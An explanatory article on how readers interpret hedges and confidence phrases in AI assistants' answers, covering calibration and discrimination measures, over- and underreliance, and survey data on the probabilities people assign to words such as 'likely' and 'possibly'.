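# How People Read Hedged Language from AI Assistants, and Whether It Changes Their Reliance

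## What a hedge is and how it can change a reader's decision

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "possibly", "likely" or "I'm not sure, but". Linguists and psychologists have spent decades studying how people hedge in speech and writing. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it), also hedge some of their answers, but research on their hedging is recent. For *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues searched for papers on how language models put uncertainty into words and found 53, the earliest from 2022.

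Suppose someone asks an assistant for the capital of Mauritania. The answer is Nouakchott, and the assistant could word it in at least four ways:

- "It's Nouakchott."
- "I'm certain it's Nouakchott."
- "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott."
- "It's Nouakchott, and I'm 80% confident."

All four are right, but a reader who doesn't know the capital can't tell, and has little besides the wording to help them decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) turned this choice into a game about capital cities. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. If p is the chance that the answer is right, relying earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so a player should rely whenever p is above one half.

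If the 80% figure is accurate, the decision is easy, because relying on the answer earns 0.6 points on average. A reader who sees "I'm not sure, maybe" has to estimate p first, and it isn't obvious whether p is above or below one half. "I'm certain" suggests a high p if the assistant uses such phrases only for answers it usually gets right. The bare answer gives no indication of p, but players relied on bare answers about as often as on confident ones.

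Outside the game, checking takes time and some mistakes do more harm than others. If a check always finds the truth, it is worth doing when (1 − p) × L is larger than c, where L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c is the loss from time spent checking. At 80% confidence, a one-minute search is worth doing if a mistake would waste an hour, since 0.2 × 60 is 12 minutes, but not if a mistake would waste three minutes. In the second case, a reader who understands the hedge perfectly would still be right to ignore it.

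### From the model's confidence to the reader's choice

A hedged answer affects a reader's decision in steps. The model assigns a probability to its answer being right (model confidence), then generates the wording. The reader uses that wording to form their own probability that the answer is right (the reader's estimate), then accepts, checks or rejects the answer.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the model's confidence in its answers separately from people's confidence in them. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities the model gave to options A to D. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Participants saw only the model's text and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In a made-up example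 illustrating the method, the model chooses a wrong option and gives it a probability of 0.46, while a reader of its fluent explanation puts the chance that it is right at 0.95.

Any of the steps can fail. A model's confidence may be higher or lower than the share of its answers that are right. Its wording may not match its confidence because, as Ulmer and colleagues argue, the wording also depends on the training text, the conversation so far and the tuning of models to be helpful. Readers may attach different numbers to the same word. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reprints survey figures in which "likely" has a median reading of 70%, with a spread of about 11 points. A reader with a sound estimate may still act against it, perhaps to save time or because they trust their own memory more.

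Failures can also cancel out. If a model's answers are right 80% of the time when they include "I'm certain," and readers have learned to take that phrase to mean 80%, it doesn't mislead them. A failure at one step is therefore weak evidence about the reader's final decision, and a study that measures only one step can't show whether hedges help.

### Hedges, boosters and plain statements

The opposite of a hedge is a booster, a word or phrase that strengthens a claim, such as "certainly" or "I'm sure". An answer with neither is a plain statement. In *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, Hyland (1998) studied hedges and boosters in 56 research papers from eight disciplines and found that their use varied widely by field. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) applied both terms to language models, though it studied the phrases in prompts given to GPT-3. Zhou and colleagues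 prefer "weakener" and "strengthener", and many papers group the two as "epistemic markers", expressions that show how strongly a speaker stands behind a claim.

Zhou and colleagues found 105 different weakeners and 76 strengtheners in the output of nine models. Some phrases are hard to classify by their vocabulary alone. "I'm somewhat sure" contains the word "sure", but it is a hedge because it weakens the claim it introduces.

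A verbal probability is a word or phrase that expresses how likely something is, such as "likely" or "doubtful". Many hedges are verbal probabilities, but some, such as "I'm no expert, but", weaken a claim without indicating even a rough probability. Numeric confidence states the probability as a number. It can be a booster, as in "99% confident", or a hedge, as in "30% confident".

### Doubt about the world, doubt about one's knowledge, and politeness

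"It may rain tomorrow" and "I think it was 1912" are both hedged, but for different reasons. Even a forecaster with excellent data might hedge about rain, because tomorrow's weather isn't settled yet. The speaker in the second example is unsure of a date that is already fixed.

Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, argue that ordinary English distinguishes doubt about something knowable, which they call epistemic, from doubt about something random, which they call aleatory. It sounds natural to be "75% sure" that the Amazon is longer than the Nile, but odd to say there is a 75% chance that it is. For getting at least one head in two flips of a fair coin, "a 75% chance" sounds natural and "I'm 75% sure" sounds strange. The researchers found this pattern in two years of *New York Times* articles and in the phrases that participants chose for different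 events. Listeners also inferred different reasoning from the two forms, even when the event was the same. The newspaper sample excluded predictions by machines, so that part of the evidence covers only human speakers.

The distinction matters to a reader deciding whether to check an answer. Looking up the year will settle the question, but looking up tomorrow's rain will at best produce another forecast. "It may rain" can be a complete and correct answer, with the hedge as part of its content. Many questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. The result of a football match, for example, depends partly on the strength of the teams, which can be studied, and partly on luck.

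Doubt about a fact can be restated as something like a chance. In an example from Ülkümen and colleagues, a person who is 90% sure that the capital of Turkey is Ankara can also think there is a 90% chance that they answered correctly, based on how often they are right when they feel this confident. Tests of an AI's confidence use this second reading. Researchers can count how many of a thousand answers given with the same confidence are right, even though nothing about each fact is random.

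People often hedge to be polite, even when they have no doubt. Someone who says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" is often quite sure that you did. Ulmer and colleagues review work showing that speakers hedge more towards people of higher status, such as a manager or teacher. Speakers also hedge to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong, and strengthen statements to persuade. Language models learn from text full of such uses, so a reader who takes every "may" as a probability will misread the polite ones. For example, if an assistant writes "you may want to double-check the second formula", the formula could be doubtful, or it could be plainly wrong and the wording just polite.

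### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 45 of every 100 claims they rate as 45% likely turn out to be true. The same test can be applied to a model's confidence, a number printed in an answer, or readers' estimates.

Steyvers and colleagues measure departures from calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The method sorts answers into bins by confidence, for instance 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1.0. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and it then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

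ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in bin m, confₘ their average confidence and accₘ the share of them that is right. The error is zero when average confidence equals accuracy in every bin. For example, 100 answers might fall into two bins of 50, with average confidences of 90% and 60%. If 35 answers in the first bin are right (70%) and 30 in the second (60%), the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, an error of 0.10 could also come from too little confidence, or from too much in one bin and too little in another.

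Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a right answer picked at random has higher confidence than a wrong answer picked at random:

AUC = [1 / (R × W)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Cᵢ > Cⱼ)

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers, Cᵢ is the confidence in right answer i, and Cⱼ is the confidence in wrong answer j. I equals 1 when the right answer has the higher confidence and 0 when it has the lower. By convention, a tie counts as one half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. For example, if the right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60% and the wrong ones have 70% and 50%, there are six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83.

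An assistant can do perfectly on either measure and badly on the other. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% confident" to every answer has a calibration error of zero but an AUC of 0.5, so the number doesn't help a reader choose which answers to check. A second assistant, equally accurate, puts 99% on each right answer and 98% on each wrong one. Its AUC is 1, but its calibration error, with all the answers in one bin, is about 0.29, and anyone who takes the numbers at face value will accept nearly everything. Readers need discrimination to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, and calibration to judge whether checking them is worth the effort.

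### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is what people say they believe about an AI or intend to do with it, which researchers measure with questionnaires. Reliance is acting on the AI's answer, which they measure by observing behavior. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments and warn against confusing the two, because someone can distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it mainly because it agrees with them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, so a rise in trust need not bring an equal rise in reliance.

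Overreliance is accepting an answer that is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring an answer that is right. Older research on automation used the words misuse and disuse for the same pair. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and a reader accepts 65 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones:

| | Reader accepts | Reader does not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
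| Answer is right | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Answer is wrong | 25 | 5 | 30 |

The overreliance rate is 25/30, or 83%, and the underreliance rate is 5/70, or 7%. The denominators differ because a reader can overrely only on wrong answers and underrely only on right ones. This reader makes 70 good decisions out of 100 (65 right answers accepted and 5 wrong ones rejected), the same number as someone who accepts every answer.

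Now suppose that a warning makes the reader trust the assistant less across the board, and they turn down a fifth of what they would have accepted, right and wrong alike. Compare this with a hedge that falls mostly on the wrong answers:

| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overreliance | Underreliance | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 65 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 83% | 7% | 70 |
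| After a general loss of trust | 52 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 67% | 26% | 62 |
| With well-placed hedges | 63 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50% | 10% | 78 |

The general loss of trust leaves the reader with eight fewer good decisions, even though it lowers overreliance. The assistant is right more often than wrong, so a reader who doubts all its answers equally rejects more right answers than wrong ones. This would still look like a success in a study that reported only overreliance. Well-placed hedges increase the number of good decisions because they direct the reader's doubt toward the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

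The accept-or-reject table puts checking in the right-hand column with outright rejection, although a reader who checks a right answer usually loses only a minute. The table also works only for answers that are simply right or wrong, and an assistant's paragraph may be partly right and partly wrong. It also doesn't record what the reader would have answered alone, so someone who already believed a falsehood before reading it from an assistant counts as overrelying even if the assistant changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used this simple method. Another 10 looked at cases where the person's own first answer differed from the AI's, which isolates the AI's influence better. However, this method requires participants to commit to an answer first, which may make them think harder than they would at home.

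Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and answered again. By design, the advice was wrong about half the time. For one group, the researchers highlighted words the model had given a low probability, which signals uncertainty visually as a hedge does in words. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, overreliance fell from 56% without highlighting to 38% with it, and underreliance rose from 34% to 48%. The fall was statistically significant but the rise was not, so the trade-off is likely but not certain here.

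A plain disclaimer reminding readers to verify the information, because the model might not know their full situation, did better on the same questions. Overreliance fell to 44% and underreliance to 29%. Individually, these changes were of borderline significance or weaker, but the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice rose significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62. This is a little surprising, because the disclaimer appeared under every answer and so gave no clue to which ones were wrong. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt habitual acceptance. When the same participants guessed the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio.

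## What numbers readers attach to hedging words

A reader who asks for Mauritania's capital and sees "It's likely Nouakchott" has to turn "likely" into something like a probability before deciding whether to look it up. Since at least the 1960s, researchers have asked people to assign such words a number from 0% to 100%. Most of these studies predate AI assistants and present the words alone or in sentences about side effects, hotel bookings and Soviet invasions. The average number people give a common word such as "likely" varies little between groups, but two people in the same group can easily differ by 20 or 30 percentage points.

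### Three ways to measure a word's meaning

The quickest method is to ask people for the one number that best fits a word. If someone answers 75% for "likely", that number is easy to average with other people's, but the same person might have found 70% or 80% just as acceptable. Researchers can instead ask for the lowest and highest chance that the person would still call "likely". This range shows how vague the word is for that person, but not which numbers inside it fit better than others.

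A membership function scores every probability from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a hedging word, where 0 means the word doesn't apply at all and 1 means it fits perfectly. The idea comes from fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can partly belong to a category. A 65% chance can be somewhat "likely", much as a person slightly above average height can be somewhat tall.

Measuring a full function takes many questions. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, had 34 Canadian military intelligence analysts rate how well each of 11 probabilities (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) could stand in for a phrase, and repeat this for eight phrases. With a larger sample of the American public they took a shortcut. They asked only for a lowest value L, a best value B and a highest value U, then joined the three points with straight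 lines to make a triangle:

μ(p) = (p − L) / (B − L) for p between L and B

μ(p) = (U − p) / (U − B) for p between B and U

μ(p) = 0 for any other p

Suppose a reader, Ann, thinks "likely" could mean anything from 55% to 90%, and that 75% fits best. A chance of 65% then scores (65 − 55) / (75 − 55), or 0.5, and a chance of 85% scores (90 − 85) / (90 − 75), or 0.33. A chance of 50% scores zero because it is outside her range. Plotted, the scores form a lopsided triangle, because 75% is closer to the top of her range than to the bottom.

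Another reader, Ben, gives 40%, 60% and 85%. For Ben, "likely" fits a 60% chance perfectly, but it fits poorly for Ann, who gives it 0.25. Ho and colleagues average individual functions to get one for the whole group. For Ann and Ben, the averaged function is above zero from 40% to 90% and peaks at only 0.7, so it is wider and flatter than either reader's own. A flat group curve may therefore come from a word that is vague for everyone, or from people who each have a different but fairly definite meaning in mind.

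A hedging word can mean different numbers to different readers, and a range of numbers to a single reader. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) noted that in the few studies able to separate these two kinds of variation, individuals were fairly consistent in the numbers they gave but differed widely from one another. Later work with membership functions suggested that the words are vague for individuals as well. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, mentions physicians for whom "possible" covered a range of 63 percentage points. A reader like that may hesitate over whether to check a hedged answer. When readers differ from one another, one can check a hedged answer and another can rely on it, without either of them hesitating.

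### From a CIA estimate to tables of averages

In March 1951, an American intelligence report concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the CIA office responsible, later opened his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) with that sentence. He had taken the phrase to mean a chance of about 65%. Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018) recount in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* that Kent then asked the members of the board that issued such estimates what they understood by the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

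Mauboussin and Mauboussin also credit Kent with a well-known test in which NATO officers converted probability phrases into numbers, though other people seem to have published it. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019) traces the test to a handbook that Scott Barclay and colleagues wrote for the US Department of Defense more than a decade after Kent's essay. Twenty-three officers read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia" that differed only in the probability phrase. They agreed about some phrases and differed widely about others. Barclay remarked that the officers plainly weren't using the standard scale Kent had proposed for such words, although they knew it. In an early CIA survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark had similarly found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents,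 but much disagreement on other expressions.

In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989) measured 18 expressions in three ways. They asked participants for the best single number for each expression, for the range of acceptable numbers, and, in reverse, for the expressions that suited each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%. The results were highly consistent across the methods, which is reassuring because most later surveys ask only for a single number. "Likely" and "probable" were synonyms, as were matching longer phrases built on them.

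Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled the average probabilities people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. The participants included students, physicians and science writers, and the studies differed in their questions and instructions. Even so, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly. The exception was "possible", which some people took literally, as any chance above zero, and others took as something closer to "barely possible".

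### What the averages look like

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combines 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018. The median study had 70 participants, and about half of the studies used students. The paper calculates a pooled average for each of the 35 expressions measured in at least four studies, using a method that allows the true average to differ from study to study.

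The averages are spread almost evenly across the scale. "Impossible" has the lowest, at 7%, and "definite" the highest, at 95%. The largest gap between neighboring expressions is between "perhaps", at 50%, and "reasonably possible", at 62%. The published standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of 0% to 14% for "impossible", 43% to 57% for "perhaps", 58% to 66% for "reasonably possible" and 90% to 99% for "definite". The average for "impossible" is above zero because some participants answered above 0% and nobody could answer below it to offset them.

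For 29 of the 35 expressions, the averages differed between studies by more than chance would explain. Vogel and colleagues combined results from several languages, and from both medical and neutral questions, and context affects how people read these words. Their pooled figures are therefore only a rough guide to what each expression means.

The average number readers attach to "likely" has been unusually stable, though. It was 72% in an American study from 1967, and 73% and 74% among the Canadian and British intelligence analysts studied by Ho and colleagues. The Dutch equivalent averaged 75% in a survey from 2018, and "likely" averaged 73% in an English-language survey published in 2026. An assistant that used "likely" for answers with about a 73% chance of being right would match its average reader's interpretation quite well.

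### How far individual readers are from the average

The 2026 figures come from an online quiz by Adam Kucharski, described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. More than 5,000 volunteers put numbers on 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the statistics below from 5,174 sets of answers. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average. The last column gives the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which holds roughly the middle 80% of answers.

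| Phrase | Average | Median | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 4% | 2% | 6.0 | 1–10% |
| Highly unlikely | 9% | 5% | 12.4 | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 19% | 20% | 11.3 | 5–30% |
| Might happen | 40% | 40% | 17.7 | 15–60% |
| About even | 50% | 50% | 3.7 | 50–50% |
| Realistic possibility | 57% | 60% | 20.5 | 25–80% |
| Better than even | 58% | 60% | 6.8 | 51–65% |
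| Probable | 71% | 75% | 12.0 | 60–85% |
| Likely | 73% | 75% | 10.3 | 60–85% |
| Very good chance | 79% | 80% | 9.9 | 70–90% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 90% | 10.9 | 75–95% |
| Almost certain | 94% | 95% | 5.8 | 90–99% |

Readers can disagree widely about what a word means even when their average answer is known precisely. With 5,174 answers, the average for "likely" is accurate to about 0.3 points either way (1.96 × 10.3 / √5,174), yet the middle 80% of answers cover 25 points. Another 5,000 participants would make the average more precise without narrowing that range, because the range reflects real differences between people. The confidence intervals from the meta-analysis likewise show where the average probably lies, not where a given reader's answer will fall.

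Readers agree well on phrases near the ends of the scale, partly because answers that average 94% can't go much higher. They can also agree well on phrases in the middle, such as "about even" and "better than even", which both refer to one half, a number every reader knows. "Realistic possibility" has almost the same average as "better than even" but three times the standard deviation.

Readers assign "might happen", "could happen" and "may happen" an average probability of about 40%, with standard deviations of 17 to 18 points. When Kucharski asked participants whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveyed the higher probability, they split almost evenly. An assistant that uses "could" and "might" to mark different degrees of doubt is therefore unlikely to convey the difference.

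In the table, "highly unlikely" appears to cause more disagreement than "unlikely", but some participants probably misread it as "highly likely". Kucharski removed extreme answers from his own analysis, published as *CAPphrase*, for this reason, but the table includes them. The volunteers were also mostly native English speakers from Britain and the United States and, as Thimons points out, highly educated. More than half of all answers were multiples of ten, so a gap of two or three points between phrases shouldn't be taken seriously.

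*Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (Willems, Albers and Smeets, 2019), a Dutch survey of 881 people, found a similar spread of answers when phrases appeared in ordinary sentences. It tested 29 phrases in statements about which readers would have no strong expectations, such as "It is likely that this hotel is fully booked". Answers for "probable" ranged from 40% to 95%. Answers for "possible" ranged from 20% to 70% and peaked near 50%. People nearly agreed only on the extremes, "always", "certain", "never" and "impossible", where answers covered about 15 percentage points.

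The sample included 226 people who were statisticians or did statistical work at least monthly. Their answers varied about as much as everyone else's, and the average readings in the two groups never differed by more than four points.

Willems and colleagues also found that the probabilities readers give to opposite words don't add up to 100%. "Likely" averaged 75% and "unlikely" 16%. Reagan and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in English, where positive words such as "likely" are generally closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. The asymmetry is much larger for "certain" and "uncertain". Nearly everyone puts "certain" close to 100%, but readers treat "uncertain" much like "maybe", at somewhere between 20% and 50%, rather than close to 0%.

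Mauboussin and Mauboussin asked 1,700 members of the public what probabilities they attach to 23 words and phrases. Most people placed a "real possibility" between about 20% and 80%, almost exactly the range Kent had heard from the board nearly seventy years earlier. Women tended to give higher numbers than men for "maybe", "possibly" and "might happen", whereas the Dutch survey found no consistent difference between the sexes. Mauboussin and Mauboussin concluded that "possible" and its variations are especially easy to misunderstand. Mosteller and Youtz had singled out "possible" in 1990 for much the same reason.

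Readers agree more closely on "probably." In the 2019 University of Illinois survey of 123 people, the middle half of answers fell between 60% and 75% for "probably" and between 65% and 75% for "likely." These ranges are narrower than the others partly because they leave out half the participants. The reported range for a word can differ by a factor of three depending only on whether it covers the middle half of readers or nearly all of them.

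### How many readers take "likely" to mean less than 60%

A standard deviation can be turned into a count of readers if their answers roughly follow a bell curve. With an average of 72.6% and a standard deviation of 10.3, the 60% mark lies

(60 − 72.6) / 10.3 = −1.22

standard deviations from the average. In a bell curve, 11% of answers fall below that point, so about one reader in nine would take "likely" to mean less than 60%.

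In the survey, the 10th percentile for "likely" is exactly 60%, so no more than 10% of participants gave a lower number. The bell curve slightly overestimates this share because it spreads answers smoothly, whereas many participants answered exactly 60%.

The estimated share of readers below 60% depends heavily on the standard deviation used. Among the 25 British intelligence analysts in the study by Ho and colleagues, the average was 74.4% and the standard deviation 9.8, which puts 7% of readers below 60%. Among 32 Canadian analysts, the average was almost the same, at 73.3%, but the standard deviation was 18.7, which puts 24% below 60%. Both groups are small and gave full membership functions, from which the researchers took the peak, so the one-in-ten figure from the large survey is safer to apply to general readers. Still, the comparison shows that the share of people who misread a word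 can differ widely between groups with similar averages.

Whether one reader in ten matters depends on the decision. In the capital-city game, the cutoff for relying on an answer was a 50% chance that it was right. Nearly everyone reads "likely" as higher than that, so the disagreement would hardly change what people do. But suppose checking takes one minute and a mistake loses three. Checking is then worthwhile if the answer has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. Readings of 60% and 85% are both well within the normal range for "likely", but they lead to different decisions. A reader who takes it to mean 60% expects to lose 1.2 minutes by not checking, and so should check. At 85%, the expected loss is only 0.45 minutes, so checking isn't worthwhile.

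Even in the simple game, "might" can lead readers to different decisions. The average reader puts it at 40% and should look the capital up, but at least a tenth of readers put it at 60% or more and should rely on the answer. Readers' decisions are most inconsistent when their estimates for a hedge fall on both sides of the probability at which they would change their minds. For ordinary decisions, that probability is often in the middle of the scale, where the vaguest words are.

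### People don't notice how much readings vary

Disagreement about what hedging words mean does more harm because people underestimate it. Brun and Teigen (1988), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' readings. On average, the ranges contained less than 65% of them. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994), in *Between-Auditor Differences in the Interpretation of Probability Phrases*, did something similar with 49 audit managers, using 17 phrases from audit practice and six variations on them. The managers' 90% ranges contained 56% of their colleagues' readings.

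If readings follow a bell curve and people center their ranges correctly, the auditors' ranges were less than half as wide as they should have been. A 90% range must extend 1.64 standard deviations to each side of the average, but a range that holds 56% of readings extends only 0.77. For "likely" in Kucharski's survey, the correct 90% range would run from about 56% to 90%. Someone who underestimated the spread as much as the auditors did would guess about 65% to 80%, which leaves out readers who take the word to mean 60%.

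If anything, doctors and auditors had an easier task than an assistant's user, since they were judging people who shared their training and used the same phrases at work. Amer and colleagues pointed out that auditors who don't know how much readings vary may never ask what a colleague meant. This applies at least as well to a person reading a chatbot's answer, who could ask "how likely?" but has no reason to if the word already seems clear. According to Dhami and Mandel, people's judgments of whether they have communicated successfully are unrelated to whether they have, so a user's feeling of having understood doesn't help much.

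### "I believe", "I'm fairly sure" and other phrases assistants use

Assistants also hedge in the first person, with phrases like "I believe", "I'm fairly sure" or "if I recall correctly". The older surveys mostly left these out, but the Illinois survey included "we believe" because intelligence analysts use it. The middle half of answers for it ran from 65% to 85%, a range twice as wide as that for "likely".

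Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human readings of such phrases on a much larger scale. They gave four language models 200 factual questions with the right answers, and had the models state each answer at five levels of confidence, from high confidence down to a refusal to answer. From the 40,000 resulting sentences they drew 10,000. Paid online workers then scored how confident each sentence sounded, from 0 to 100, ignoring whether it was true. Five people scored every sentence. The paper prints a few examples with all five scores:

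| Sentence (shortened) | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that the founding year … is 1853" | 90 | 85–95 |
| "The first meeting … happened in South Carolina" | 78 | 70–85 |
| "The general consensus is that …" | 70 | 60–80 |
| "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height" | 62 | 55–70 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been …" | 55 | 45–65 |
| "I cannot confirm the specific day …" | 35 | 25–45 |

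The phrases rank in a sensible order, and the booster "I'm positive" has the narrowest range. The plain statement about South Carolina scores 12 points lower than "I'm positive", so these readers didn't treat the absence of a hedge as complete certainty. All five people heard some confidence in "I cannot confirm", which is more surprising because a reader could take it as a refusal to answer and score it near zero.

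People probably differ on such phrases by more than the 10 or 20 points in these examples, because the researchers wanted one dependable score per sentence and screened out much of the disagreement. They first identified careful workers, who always gave refusals a 0 as the instructions required. For each confidence level, they took these workers' average score and kept only answers within one standard deviation of it. If everyone had scored like the careful workers and the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the answers would have passed. Only 12,762 of 50,000 did, or roughly a quarter. Carelessness surely explains part of the loss, as some workers gave refusals a score of 100, but the filter would also remove an attentive person who hears "I think" as stronger than most people do.

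The final set kept only sentences with at least three surviving scores, which were 1,622 of the original 10,000. It is useful for ranking phrases by how confident they sound on average. The older surveys are a better guide to how much readers differ, even though their phrases are less like an assistant's.

The workers' scores for "I believe" also aren't independent readings, because the instructions showed them a sample sentence beginning "I believe the paper was published" and gave it a score of 60. The models wrote "I believe" and "I'm pretty sure" (similar to "I'm fairly sure") when asked for moderate confidence. The researchers coded that level as 75 out of 100 when they trained a program to score hedges. "I believe" also appeared one level down, combined with "might have been".

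Tao and colleagues themselves doubt that a single number can represent a hedging phrase. They write that 30% and 70% could both be reasonable scores for "I believe the answer is apple". In the capital-city game, a player who reads the phrase as 70% should rely on the answer, while one who reads it as 30% should look it up.

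## How context, phrasing and language change the reading

The same reader can also give a word different probabilities in different sentences. "Possibly" may suggest a much lower chance in "it's possibly malaria" than in "it's possibly a cold". Surveys that show people the word alone miss this, but putting it in a sentence doesn't make readers agree more. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, cite studies of political forecasters and college students who disagreed more about most expressions in a specific context than without one, probably because they also understood the context differently.

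### How common the event is

The base rate of an event is how often it happens in general. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986) tested whether base rates influence how professional weather forecasters interpret such expressions. The forecasters should have been hard to sway, because the US National Weather Service let them write "chance" of rain only for probabilities of 30% to 50%, and "likely" only for 60% or 70%.

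The researchers also tested the same words in medical statements. On average, the forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% when it referred to an ankle twisted in a soccer game being sprained rather than broken, and 18% when it referred to life-threatening effects from a flu shot. Sprains are common and deadly reactions to flu shots are very rare, so the forecasters let the likelihood of the event affect how they read the word, even though their employer had defined it for them.

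In a second experiment, students read matched forecasts that differed only in how likely the event was beforehand. They gave "probable" snow in the mountains of North Carolina a higher probability in December than in October. Their answers looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the event's base rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader takes "possible" to mean 40% and gives the word and the base rate equal weight. That reader would put an event that happens 60% of the time at (40 + 60) / 2, or 50%, and one that happens 4% of the time at 22%. Base rates strongly affected how students read neutral words such as "possible" and high-probability words such as "usually", but had much less effect on low-probability words such as "rarely".

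Whether this averaging is a mistake depends on what the writer meant. Suppose someone describes a rash and an assistant replies that it's "possibly" a rare condition. If "possibly" stands for a 40% chance, that estimate presumably already accounts for the condition's rarity, and a reader who lowers it to 22% counts the rarity twice. If the assistant uses "possibly" for anything it can't rule out, the reader is right to lower the number. The reader can't tell from the word alone which way the assistant is using it.

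Base rates also affect how people understand numbers. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes an experiment by Windschitl and Weber in which everyone read that a traveler had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. People who thought the trip was to Calcutta tended to call this "somewhat unlikely", while those who thought it was to Honolulu preferred phrases such as "quite unlikely". The Calcutta group later remembered a higher number.

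### How serious or welcome the event is

Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, so an experiment on the effect of seriousness has to hold the base rate constant. Weber and Hilton tried to do this in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990). They asked people what number a doctor meant by a phrase such as "slight chance" when talking about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. According to Patt and Schrag, people at first gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions, as the base rates would suggest. Once they learned that the conditions were equally common, their numbers rose with seriousness, but fell again for life-threatening conditions. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither seriousness nor base rate explained.

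Later results on the effect of an event's seriousness don't all agree. Patt and Schrag surveyed 152 science students in Boston, half of whom put a number on a television forecast of "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". The most common answer was 1–10% for a hurricane and 10–33% for snow flurries. The other half put a 10% chance into words, and chose stronger words for the hurricane. Patt and Schrag concluded that forecasters exaggerate dangerous events and that audiences expect and correct for this. However, they didn't tell the students that the two events were equally common, so the lower numbers may just reflect a belief that hurricanes rarely hit Boston. Wallsten and Budescu also cite a study of cancer patients who responded similarly to the same words about death and about illness after a blood transfusion. The evidence that seriousness matters is therefore weaker than the evidence that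 base rates do.

People may also interpret a word as a higher probability when they like the outcome. In a French study that Wallsten and Budescu review, participants assigned numbers to 24 expressions used in predictions about schoolchildren. On average, they gave the same expression a higher number when it described a child's chance of passing a test than when it described the chance of failing.

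### "Possibly" as a way to soften bad news

In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) proposed that people infer a higher probability from a hedge when the outcome is more serious because they hear the hedge as tact. They asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and separately that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. Insomnia and deafness were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then chose whether the doctor had said "possibly" out of uncertainty or to announce the news tactfully. The table gives the average of the probabilities that participants rated as the best match.

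| Condition | Share who heard tact | Reading if they heard tact | Reading if they heard doubt | Overall reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 17% | 71% | 57% | 59% |
| Deafness | 60% | 74% | 55% | 67% |

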